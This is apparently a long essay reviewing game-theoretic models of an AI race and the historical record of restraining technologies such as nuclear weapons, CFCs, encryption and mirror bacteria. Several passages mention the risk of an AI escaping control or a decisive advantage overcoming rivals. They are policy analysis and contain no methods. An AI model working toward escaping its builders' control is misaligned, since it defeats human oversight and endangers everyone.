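*Water Above the Ocean* is a reply to Barnett and colleagues from a self-described technodeterminist. The writer believes that how people produce things strongly shapes their society. Rice farmers, for example, need shared irrigation and must coordinate when they drain their fields, while a family can grow wheat on its own. But the writer points out that plenty of the world's water is far from the valley floor, some of it in mountain lakes and some frozen for over a million years. Societies can also stay the same for a long time, as the Amish have.

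The Amish are a weaker example of a society choosing its technology than they seem. They can safely reject cars because the United States defends them with a military that uses motor vehicles. They also do nothing to stop anyone else from buying a car. A ban on superintelligence would have to restrain people who want to build it, including some who have no one else to protect them.

The writer makes a better point about how countries can reach the same outcome in different ways. Britain was always going to lose its empire, the writer argues, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while in India millions of people had to leave their homes and hundreds of thousands died. Similarly, faster automation would leave people less time to prepare. The writer doesn't want America to stop its AI progress alone, and counts the lives that would be lost to a delay. But the writer,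 though a determinist, still thinks timing and steering matter a great deal.

Jan Kulveit, the critic of successionism, doesn't accept that the destination is fixed either. He grants that humanity is not yet a very coordinated agent, but argues that a civilisation can become more coordinated. A civilisation that could act on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop. If he is right, the failures of past bans are a poor guide to the future, because for most of history nobody could send a message around the world. In 1865 twenty European states agreed on common rules for the telegraph, and by 1980 countries had worked together to eradicate smallpox.

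Kulveit's hope depends on coordination improving soon enough. He describes a race between people building tools for coordination and people trying to make human labour worthless. The companies automating labour now have far more money.

### What would count against each side

Drago's most serious objection is that nobody could ever prove Barnett and colleagues wrong. They can say that any technology people build offered a decisive advantage, and that any technology people leave alone wasn't important.

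The remedy is to judge the technology before anyone knows the outcome. Generals, investors and engineers could estimate how large its advantage would be, how soon that advantage would arrive and what the nearest substitute is. Barnett and colleagues' explanation of cloning meets this standard fairly well, since anyone could have said beforehand that children take a long time to grow up. The condition about substitutes is harder to assess, because governments can help create a substitute by paying for it, as they did with solar power.

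Suppose experts had agreed in advance that a technology would give quick, overwhelming advantages and had no close substitute. If several countries could build it and none had done so fifty years later, that would be strong evidence against the rule. A determinist could always ask for another fifty years, so to make a real prediction they would have to set a deadline.

People who believe in restraint should also say what would change their minds. If a ban covered every country able to build a technology and gave inspectors real access, and somebody still built it about when forecasters had expected it without a ban, that would be evidence that restraint doesn't work. Several such cases would be very strong evidence, and believers in restraint could not reasonably dismiss each one by saying the ban had been too weak.

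Dafoe's account would be less plausible if states with dangerous neighbours often ignored effective weapons and came to no harm, or if countries without rivals adopted new technology as fast as countries with many.

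## When does competition force everyone to build?

Many people apply reasoning like Dafoe's to superintelligence and conclude that each country has to build it because the other will. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who thinks any arms control treaty would be extremely unstable because the temptation to break it and race ahead would be too great. Whether he is right depends on each country's payoffs from keeping or breaking the treaty.

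For the two bakeries, opening on Sunday always paid. Now suppose that any shop that opened on Sunday might burn down the whole street. Each owner would have a selfish reason to stay closed, and the likelier a fire, the stronger that reason would be. Superintelligence may be more like this second case. *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that unlike a missile, which mainly harms the enemy, an AI that escapes control also threatens the country that built it.

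### Two countries and one danger

Suppose two countries can each build a superintelligence or hold back. The numbers here are invented. If both hold back, each gets 0. If one builds alone and avoids disaster, it gains 10 and its rival loses 10. If both build and avoid disaster, each is as likely to win as to lose, so its expected gain is 0. If there is a disaster, each loses 100, whoever caused it. Let q be the chance of disaster with one builder and r the chance with two.

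If q = 5% and r = 10%, a lone builder expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Its rival, which held back, expects 0.95 × (−10) − 0.05 × 100 = −14.5. If both build, each expects −0.10 × 100 = −10. The table gives the same calculations for two more dangerous cases.

| q and r | Build alone | Hold while the rival builds | Both build | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 4.5 | −14.5 | −10 | Always build |
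| 15% and 20% | −6.5 | −23.5 | −20 | Do what the rival does |
| 20% and 30% | −12 | −28 | −30 | Always hold |

At 5% and 10%, a country whose rival holds back gets 4.5 by building and 0 by holding back. If the rival builds, the country gets −10 by building and −14.5 by holding back. Each country does better by building whatever its rival does, so both build and get −10, when both could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it is usually the case people have in mind when they say that competition forces everyone to build.

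At 15% and 20%, a lone builder expects to lose 6.5, so neither country wants to build if the other holds. But if the other builds, −20 is better than −23.5. This is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to go ahead if it doesn't. Both holding and both building are stable here, because neither country gains by changing its choice alone. (Game theorists call such a stable pair of choices a Nash equilibrium.)

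At 20% and 30%, holding is better in both situations, so neither country builds even if it distrusts the other completely.

A country that builds alone expects 10(1 − q) − 100q, or 10 − 110q, which falls below zero once q passes about 9.1%. Above that point, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because a country does better to hold if its rival holds. If its rival builds, holding makes sense only if a second builder would add a lot of danger. When q is 20%, for example, r, the risk when both build, has to be above 28%. If r were 25%, the countries would be back in an assurance game, where each does best by matching the other's choice.

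In a fourth case, q is 5% but r is 20%, so each country wants to build only if the other doesn't. Game theorists call this "chicken", and it rewards whoever starts first and convinces the other that it won't turn back.

### When the two sides disagree

Suppose one country, North, believes the chances are 5% and 10%, while its rival, South, believes they are 15% and 20%. North will build whatever South does. South would prefer that both held, but it can see that North is going to build. It expects to lose 20 if it builds too and 23.5 if it holds. South therefore builds, so one optimistic country is enough to start a race.

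Frightening South further wouldn't stop North. If South came to believe the figures were 20% and 30%, it would drop out and leave North to build alone. To make restraint stable, someone would have to change North's mind or threaten it with a penalty larger than the 4.5 it expects to gain.

Two frightened countries can also end up racing if each underestimates the other's fear. If both put the risks at 15% and 20%, but each thinks the other puts them at 5% and 10%, each expects the other to build and therefore builds. Public statements of concern are weak evidence of what a rival will do, because an optimistic country also has a reason to sound worried. An optimistic North gets 4.5 if South holds and −10 if South builds.

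Holding is a country's better choice only if the other side is likely enough to hold too. Let p be the chance that it does. At risks of 15% and 20%, a country that holds expects to lose 23.5(1 − p), and one that builds expects to lose 6.5p + 20(1 − p), so holding is better if p is above 35%. At 10% and 15%, which are just too high for a prisoner's dilemma, p has to be above 80%. The two countries therefore need more trust in each other when they think building is less dangerous.

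### What the first boundary depends on

In general, if winning is worth W and disaster means a loss of D, building alone is no longer worthwhile once the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). In the example, that is 10/110, or about 9%. The forum post uses this kind of calculation to answer Hunter Ash, who argues that countries can't escape the race unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". Ash would be right if disaster were about as bad as winning is good. If disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and the post notes that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Elon Musk have both given probabilities at least that high.

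*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a game with the same three outcomes but much higher boundaries. Only unsafe development is stable when the risk is below about 51.5%, only safe development is stable above about 92.1%, and either is stable in between. The boundaries are higher because a disaster in that game only wipes out the developer's winnings, while in the example above the loss is ten times the value of winning.

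The formula has no term for how bad it is to lose, so the post concludes that fear of losing can never turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. That is correct, but Aschenbrenner's worry still has force because the fear makes restraint harder. Suppose the loser loses 50 instead of 10, and the chances of disaster are still 15% and 20%. If both build and avoid disaster, each now expects −20, the average of 10 and −50. Building alone is no more attractive than before, but holding while the rival builds is far worse. To be willing to hold, each side must now be about 77% confident that the other will hold too, up from 35%.

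### How careful are the racers?

In these examples a country either builds or doesn't. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful developers will be once they are all racing. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and an upper limit µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

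A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is large, meaning that skill decides the race, a team gains little by cutting corners.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero when µ is at least en. With µ = 1 and full enmity, the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity lowers it to zero for two teams and 60% for five.

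Disaster is usually more likely when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, about 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if each knows both. A team that knows it is weak takes less care over safety because it has little other chance of winning. When teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest always wins, but it takes only as much care as its lead allows. If it is ahead by 0.3 and enmity is at its maximum, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing a disaster. This is worrying because the AI industry's leading models are nearly tied, and a smaller lead means less care.

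There are exceptions. If teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a lot, adding teams lowers the risk, because a weak team is then less likely to win. And when enmity is low and skill matters little (low µ), it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than only their own.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring lines of research where recklessness brings little advantage. The last is a form of steering and could work even if nobody agreed to stop. But every team in the model is already racing, so it can't show whether they would all have preferred to hold back.

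### Newer models

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two countries that each choose between a careful pace and a faster one. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If either country speeds up, both lose c because of the added risk. A careful country has probability x of beating a hasty one. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. Otherwise, their choice has the structure of an assurance game.

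Suppose winning is worth 80 more than coming second, and a careful country has a 20% chance of beating a hasty one. If both are careful and evenly matched, speeding up raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, a gain worth 0.3 × 80 = 24. Mutual care is stable if the shared harm from speeding up is greater than 24. Mutual haste is also stable in this model, because the shared harm is the same whether one country speeds up or both do, so a country never benefits from holding back against a hasty rival. The "always hold" case arises only if a second builder adds danger.

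In another version of the model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. A country might then hold back because it fears that racing now will make its rival race in every later round. This threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the rival can't retaliate once the race has ended. So if the temptation to race is stronger than the shared danger, an agreement will be easier to keep while AGI still seems far off.

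*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as able to sabotage each other. In the one-shot game, both choose sabotage even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Root finds that repeated play, the prospect of "wonder weapons" and the option of striking first each make the rivalry worse. Like the other modellers, though, he finds that cooperation could become possible once he adds a risk of catastrophe that builds up over time.

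*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, one of which may be ahead of the other. Each can race, with a 15% chance of disaster if it wins, or pause to make its work safe. Suppose the two are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win. The paper's formulas then imply that both will race unless disaster is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Above that level, a mutual pause is stable if the states trust each other. Each will pause regardless of what the other does only if disaster is nearly nine times as bad. Doubling the uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because skipping safety work then gives a state less of an advantage.

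When one state is well ahead, another outcome, called "subversion", becomes possible. The leader fears disaster and expects to win anyway, so it pauses. The state behind sees a chance to overtake the leader and races. A leader that pauses alone therefore can't count on the others to follow its example.

In this model, two states that pause still reach superintelligence safely, and one of them still wins. The results therefore support a delay for safety work much more than a permanent ban.

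*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses Amodei's September 2026 proposal to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to go, and both risk disaster whenever the leading system is ahead of what safety research can handle. The firms have more reason to slow down when safety research is faster, the hazard is greater, or they are more patient. But in at least one version of the model, both firms racing remains an equilibrium even if safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can.

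Models seem to give conflicting results about secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues find that teams are safest when they know nothing about each other. But according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh find in a 2026 model that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. The most likely explanation is that the teams in the older model have no agreement to keep. Without one, learning that a rival is close only adds pressure, while parties to an agreement need to know whether the others are cheating. Publishing every laboratory's progress without an agreement might therefore do harm.

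### Is the race self-defeating?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from two premises held by people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence. The first is that the first state to succeed would gain the kind of decisive military advantage Shulman describes, enough to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. The second is that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both premises are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the state that does it.

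A race to build superintelligence could lead to war. If an American superintelligence would leave China defenceless, China has a strong reason to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. The United States could avoid an attack if China didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no rival to race against. It could try to keep the project secret, though the data centres would be hard to hide. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be close and neither country would have time to spare for safety.

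Racing for a decisive advantage also risks loss of control. Such an advantage depends on very rapid progress, which would leave little time to develop control methods, and a system that escaped could defeat every army in the world. Even if the builders kept control, a handful of people would command a force stronger than the rest of their own country. Katzke and Futerman doubt that American democracy would survive this, which weakens the argument for racing to protect it.

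They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will. They therefore say that verification could be "far from perfect" and still be good enough.

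Another of their examples is much less reassuring. In it, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build if it holds back. It regards China building as equally bad whether or not China keeps control. A state that cares only about its survival builds, because 10% is less than 20%. It would hold back only if an agreement made it more than 90% confident that China was holding back too, which would take very good verification.

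Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that it is much more likely if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage than if it doesn't. A government could accept that and still put the chance of losing control at 2%. In the worked example, it would then build unless the other dangers raised the total above 9.1%. Its decision would therefore depend heavily on whether it takes the risk of war seriously. The danger to democracy may matter little to the people deciding, since they might end up with the power themselves.

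Katzke and Futerman also think that a treaty would hardly need enforcement, because rational states would have no reason to break it. This holds only if both sides are frightened enough. North, the optimist in the earlier example, would break a treaty even if North were certain that South was complying. Inspectors could tell South about the violation, but only a penalty would give North a reason to stop.

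A government terrified of superintelligence may still build it if it is sure that its rival is building in secret, and it could be wrong about the rival. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, even though many American politicians and executives talk as if it were. If they are right, the United States could create the race it fears by giving China a reason to build.

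Katzke and Futerman show that someone who cites a decisive advantage as a reason to race can't then ignore what that advantage would mean for the other side and for safety, but they don't show that every rational state would hold back.

### What the models settle and what they assume

In the models, "they will build it anyway" is a good reason to build if the danger is small compared with the prize, or if the danger is larger but the rival can't be trusted. It isn't a sufficient reason by itself, though, and it can be a bad one even when true if each additional builder makes disaster much more likely. Whether racing is rational depends on beliefs about danger and on trust, and both can change. So competition alone doesn't establish the premise missing from Sutton's argument, that no coalition could stop every builder.

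The models can't show which case the world is in. In the worked example, a small change in q can turn one game into another. Real governments have only rough estimates of q, and experts disagree widely about it. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could look at the same evidence and reach different conclusions about who is ahead.

Most of the models also treat a state as if it had a single set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that an American government faces an election every four years and may care more about winning it than about a danger ten years away. A commenter on the forum post suggests that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may believe that building it quickly will decide whether they die or live almost forever. The prize is then much larger for the leader than for the country, which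 moves the boundary at W/(W + D) up.

Nearly all of the models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same simplification but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may also be racing. Trust is harder to sustain with more players. If a country is 95% sure that each of ten rivals is holding back, and the rivals choose independently, it can be only about 60% sure that all ten are. In the worked example, 60% would be enough at 15% and 20%, where the country needs to be 35% sure, but not at 10% and 15%, where it needs to be 80% sure.

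## What does the record of restricted technologies show?

In the models, restraint looks fragile when many players have to trust one another, but far fewer countries have built nuclear weapons than people feared in the 1960s. In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975, up from four. By 1975 there were about seven, counting India, which had tested a device the year before, and Israel, which has never admitted to having the bomb. Today there are nine. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the UN's nuclear agency, said in 2004 that by some estimates forty or more countries had the know-how to build nuclear weapons.

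Several countries have given up nuclear weapons programmes. Sweden abandoned its programme in the 1960s, American pressure ended South Korea's in the 1970s and Taiwan's in the 1980s, and South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to let inspectors into their civilian nuclear plants.

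It is hard to say how much the treaty slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy wanted a ban on nuclear tests, so he had a reason to pick a frightening forecast. Many of the countries that could have built a bomb also had an American or Soviet promise of protection, so they had less need for one. The inspectors also missed a large secret nuclear programme in Iraq, which was discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

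The record on biological weapons is worse. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because the country had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons, but gave nobody the right to inspect laboratories. The Soviet Union signed it and within about two years set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation at the centre of a secret weapons programme that came to employ tens of thousands of people.

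In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected a biological weapons programme but knew little about its scale until a senior scientist defected in 1989, and Russia admitted to it only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who also defected, later wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If so, inspecting the closed American laboratories might have done more good than another promise not to develop such weapons.

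### Bans with a substitute at hand

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. They later tightened this to a full phase-out, by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 in poorer ones. Every UN member has since joined the treaty, and the parties have eliminated about 99% of the chemicals it controls. Scientists expect ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level around 2040.

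The restriction on CFCs helped to create the substitutes that are often credited for its success. DuPont, the largest producer, stopped looking for substitutes around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and started again in 1986, when a treaty seemed close. The substitutes made the restriction bearable because people could keep their refrigerators.

Cheating on CFCs is also unusually easy to catch, because the gases mix through the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one of these gases had been rising since about 2012. Researchers used measurements in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

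European farmers had an even easier substitute for genetically modified crops because they could keep planting ordinary seed. From 1998 to 2004 the European Union approved no new modified crops. Since 2015 its member states have been able to ban their cultivation, and many do. Farmers in the EU grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. But farmers elsewhere plant roughly 200 million hectares of modified crops, and Europe imports modified soya to feed its animals. The EU kept most modified crops out of its fields but did not stop the technology. In December 2025 its negotiators provisionally agreed to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants.

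Civilian nuclear power followed a similar pattern, at greater expense. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimates what various countries have given up. American reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much, largely because regulators kept adding safety requirements, some of them during construction. Hardly anyone in the United States has started building a reactor since. AI Impacts estimates that under better rules the country could save $16 billion a year by moving a fifth of its electricity from coal to nuclear, but that replacing natural gas instead would bring almost no direct saving.

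Germany decided to close its reactors after the 2011 Fukushima accident. According to a study that AI Impacts cites, closing half of them added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit from avoided waste and accident risk was about $0.2 billion. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after Chernobyl, and in 2011 94% of voters rejected a plan to bring it back. France, meanwhile, gets about 70% of its electricity from reactors.

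### A ban on software

Strong encryption scrambles messages so well that even a government can't read them. The United States classed it as a munition, so companies needed a licence to export it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal investigators pursued him for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then his supporters had found that they could also get around the rules by printing the program's source code as a book, exporting the book legally and scanning it in Europe.

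In 1993 the Clinton administration also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but let the government obtain the keys, and hardly anyone wanted it. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries, and in January 2000 the government dropped most of its export rules on encryption.

US export controls on encryption failed (Barnett and colleagues describe a collapse within five years), but for a while they steered the technology towards a less secure version. American companies sold foreigners web browsers with deliberately weak keys, one of which a French student broke in eight days in 1995. Twenty years later, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using such keys.

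### Pausing before anyone builds it

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, or DNA spliced together from different organisms. They worried that someone might accidentally give bacteria genes for toxins, drug resistance or cancer. As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the pause, which lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules, with stricter rules for more dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as the feared accidents didn't happen. By 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria.

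Asilomar succeeded in delaying and steering recombinant DNA research, and nobody there was trying to prevent it. The pause was also easy to maintain, because few laboratories could do the experiments, their scientists knew one another, and anyone who cheated would have had trouble publishing the results.

The campaign against mirror bacteria aims for more. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, but life uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids and right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of every such molecule. Immune systems and predators of bacteria rely on molecules that fit the natural forms, so they might be unable to stop it from spreading through people, animals and plants.

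Adamala and Glass say in *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn* that they began working towards a mirror cell around 2018. They now want such work to stop unless compelling evidence shows that the danger is acceptable. In December 2024, they and the rest of a group of scientists published a warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. The group thought building a mirror organism was at least a decade away, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

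The restrictions so far mostly limit funding. ECOticias reports that the Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy have refused to fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms. In July 2026 the United States barred federal funding for several kinds of dangerous biological research. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes a footnote that adds the creation of mirror organisms. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, 2026).

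A funding rule doesn't criminalize the work, and it has much less effect on privately funded laboratories. In September, Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported that no government had yet outlawed mirror-life research, and that the American administration would need Congress to pass a law before it could regulate privately funded work.

The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that some researchers thought it unwise to call for a moratorium so long before anyone had shown that mirror life was feasible. But acting early has advantages. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that governments can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop it spreading, because once it exists others can copy the design and see that it is worthwhile. An early ban also threatens fewer careers.

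No mirror bacterium exists in 2026, but that isn't evidence that the campaign works, because even its founders thought nobody could build one yet. Nautilus provides better evidence, reporting that some researchers who had considered making mirror organisms have stopped. Still, the WHO (2026) said in February that scientists had begun early work towards mirror bacteria, and BBC Science Focus reports that the UN's scientific advisory board concluded in March that the ability to build them was growing. Few people want to ban individual mirror molecules, because they could make longer-lasting drugs. But every mirror enzyme that a drug company learns to make is also a part for a mirror cell, which illustrates Bostrom's point that neglected projects get easier.

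Mirror life is also an easy case for restraint. Nuclear weapons gave countries a strategic advantage, whereas mirror bacteria seem to have few substantial benefits (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) advise the United States to commit to never creating mirror life, even if it suspects that others are trying to. Such a promise would be risky for a decisive weapon, but it makes sense for mirror life because having a mirror bacterium is no defence against somebody else's.

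That reasoning won't deter someone who wants to do as much harm as possible. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticises a plan for researchers to agree among themselves where to stop, because the plan takes too little account of such people. For now they would need enormous resources and expertise to create mirror life, and Think Global Health argues for keeping it that difficult.

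### Does restraint fail when the prize is large?

The entries for advantage and visibility in this table are rough judgments.

| Case | Advantage forgone | Substitutes | Capable parties | Visibility | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Very large, military | An ally's protection | Perhaps 40 states | Tests high, early work low | Prevention failed; spread limited |
| Biological weapons | Modest for nuclear powers | Other weapons | Dozens of states | Very low | Failed in the Soviet Union; most states abstain |
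| CFCs | Moderate, commercial | Good, partly thanks to the rules | Dozens of producers | High | Steered to other chemicals |
| Recombinant DNA | Small over a few months | Safer experiments | Few laboratories at first | Moderate | Delayed about seven months, then steered |
| Civilian nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year in some countries | Coal, gas, renewables | Dozens of states | Very high | Prevented in some countries, delayed in others |
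| Modified crops in Europe | Moderate, for farmers | Ordinary seed, imports | Several seed companies | Fairly high | Delayed in Europe only |
| Strong encryption | Large, commercial | Poor | Anyone with a computer | Very low | Failed after some delay |
| Mirror bacteria | Little known | Mirror molecules for drugs | Few laboratories | Low to moderate | Undecided |

Barnett and colleagues treat nuclear weapons as the true test of their rule about quick, overwhelming advantages. No other case in the table clearly meets the rule's conditions. The one serious attempt to prevent a nuclear arms race altogether came in 1946, when the United States proposed to put all dangerous atomic work under an international authority and to give up its own bombs once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first, and tested its own bomb in 1949. The rule holds in this case, but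 the evidence is a single attempt, made after one country already had the weapon.

The rule explains less well why about thirty countries that could build nuclear weapons have not done so. An ally's protection could explain why Japan and West Germany held back, but not why Sweden did, since it was neutral. Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all had dangerous enemies, doubted that anyone would save them, and built the bomb, much as Dafoe's account of military competition would predict.

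Restraint also failed when the technology offered a smaller advantage. The Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear warheads when it broke the Biological Weapons Convention, so biological weapons are unlikely to have given it an overwhelming advantage. It cheated because it could do so in secret. Encryption was more valuable, but the controls on it failed mainly because one person could write the software and anyone could copy it. Barnett and colleagues also cite Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century. Smugglers got around it by taking the designs abroad, which was possible because designs, unlike a nuclear power station, are easy to carry.

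The potential gain from a technology matters, then, but so do secrecy and the number of people who can do the work. None of these cases combines an overwhelming potential gain with a ban that covered every capable party and gave inspectors real access before anyone had built the technology. Nobody knows whether such a ban would work. Claims that it is bound to fail are based on weaker bans, while claims that it could succeed are based on technologies that offered less to gain.

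### Is blocking usually a mistake?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, argues that people often hold back valuable technologies. Her examples include nuclear energy, genetically modified food, recombinant DNA and much of medicine. American regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also thinks that the economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people assume, even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug from it until 1939.

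Penicillin, like the maser, was neglected rather than restrained. Grace's more useful point is her suspicion that many people treat a delay as worthless if it can't last forever, and a rule as useless if it wouldn't stop every project.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* adds two cases to nuclear power. One is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, which might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for a cost of $1–10 billion. Opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. The other is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These trials might have brought forward covid vaccines by more than a month, but nobody ran one until several vaccines had approval. A drug company that infected volunteers in defiance of medical ethics would have risked far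 more than a fine. Professional disapproval was a major obstacle in both cases.

AI Impacts acknowledges the obvious weakness in these cases, which is that it is unclear who had an incentive to pursue the technologies. A technology can be worth trillions to humanity but very little to anyone able to build it. No company could have charged the world for a cooler climate, and Pfizer would not necessarily have sold more doses by finishing its vaccine a month earlier. AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create, so they have more reason to resist restrictions.

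The economist Robin Hanson draws the opposite lesson in a 2026 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He says that people who feared big changes have often managed to block them in some large region for a time, and that on average this has gone quite badly for the region. He would therefore want concrete reasons to think a particular change is unusually dangerous before resisting it. He also objects to the idea of a well-timed pause. He has not seen a committee with the power to wait until a change seems good and then allow it; in his view, committees have typically blocked the change indefinitely. He thinks a committee able to pause AI worldwide would need frighteningly large powers, and that people would learn little while they waited.

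Hanson lists no cases, but AI Impacts describes some that support his view. Judging by the figures above, Germany's exit from nuclear power looks like a costly mistake. Critics of spraying particles object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but their opposition prevents the experiments that could show it. Regulators are blamed if they approve something harmful and get little credit if they approve something that goes well, which would explain why pauses tend to drag on.

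Still, Hanson's claim about committees is too strong. The scientists at Asilomar ended their own pause after seven months. In 2014 the US government stopped funding some experiments that could make dangerous viruses more dangerous, and it resumed the funding in 2017 once it had a review process. Medicines regulators routinely make companies wait for evidence. In 1960 Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration held up approval of thalidomide, a sedative that went on to cause severe birth defects in some 10,000 children, nearly all in other countries. The agency approved the drug in 1998, under strict controls, for a complication of leprosy. Hanson could fairly answer that one drug is not a big change of the kind he means.

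A commenter on Overcoming Bias objects more generally that Hanson's evidence comes from regions that blocked something while others went ahead, whereas a global pause would leave no outsiders for anyone to fall behind. Japan's isolation, for example, became dangerous only because other countries had gone ahead. The Montreal Protocol, which covered the whole world, has gone well.

But a global rule only removes the losses that come from falling behind. Everyone would still go without the benefits of the technology, such as a cure. And as the same commenter says, there would be nobody outside the pause to show what people were losing by waiting. Germans can look at France to see what they gave up by abandoning nuclear power, and the Belgian parliament repealed its own nuclear phase-out law in 2025. A mistaken worldwide ban would be much harder to recognize. So the reply answers Hanson's point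 about regional decline but makes his worry about indefinite blocks more serious.

### How far the record can be stretched

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases as investigated. It lists CFCs, modified crops and various weapons as plausible cases that nobody on the project has studied. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. This is a sensible way to show that restraint happens, but it can't show how often restraint works, because the researchers were looking for technologies that people had resisted.

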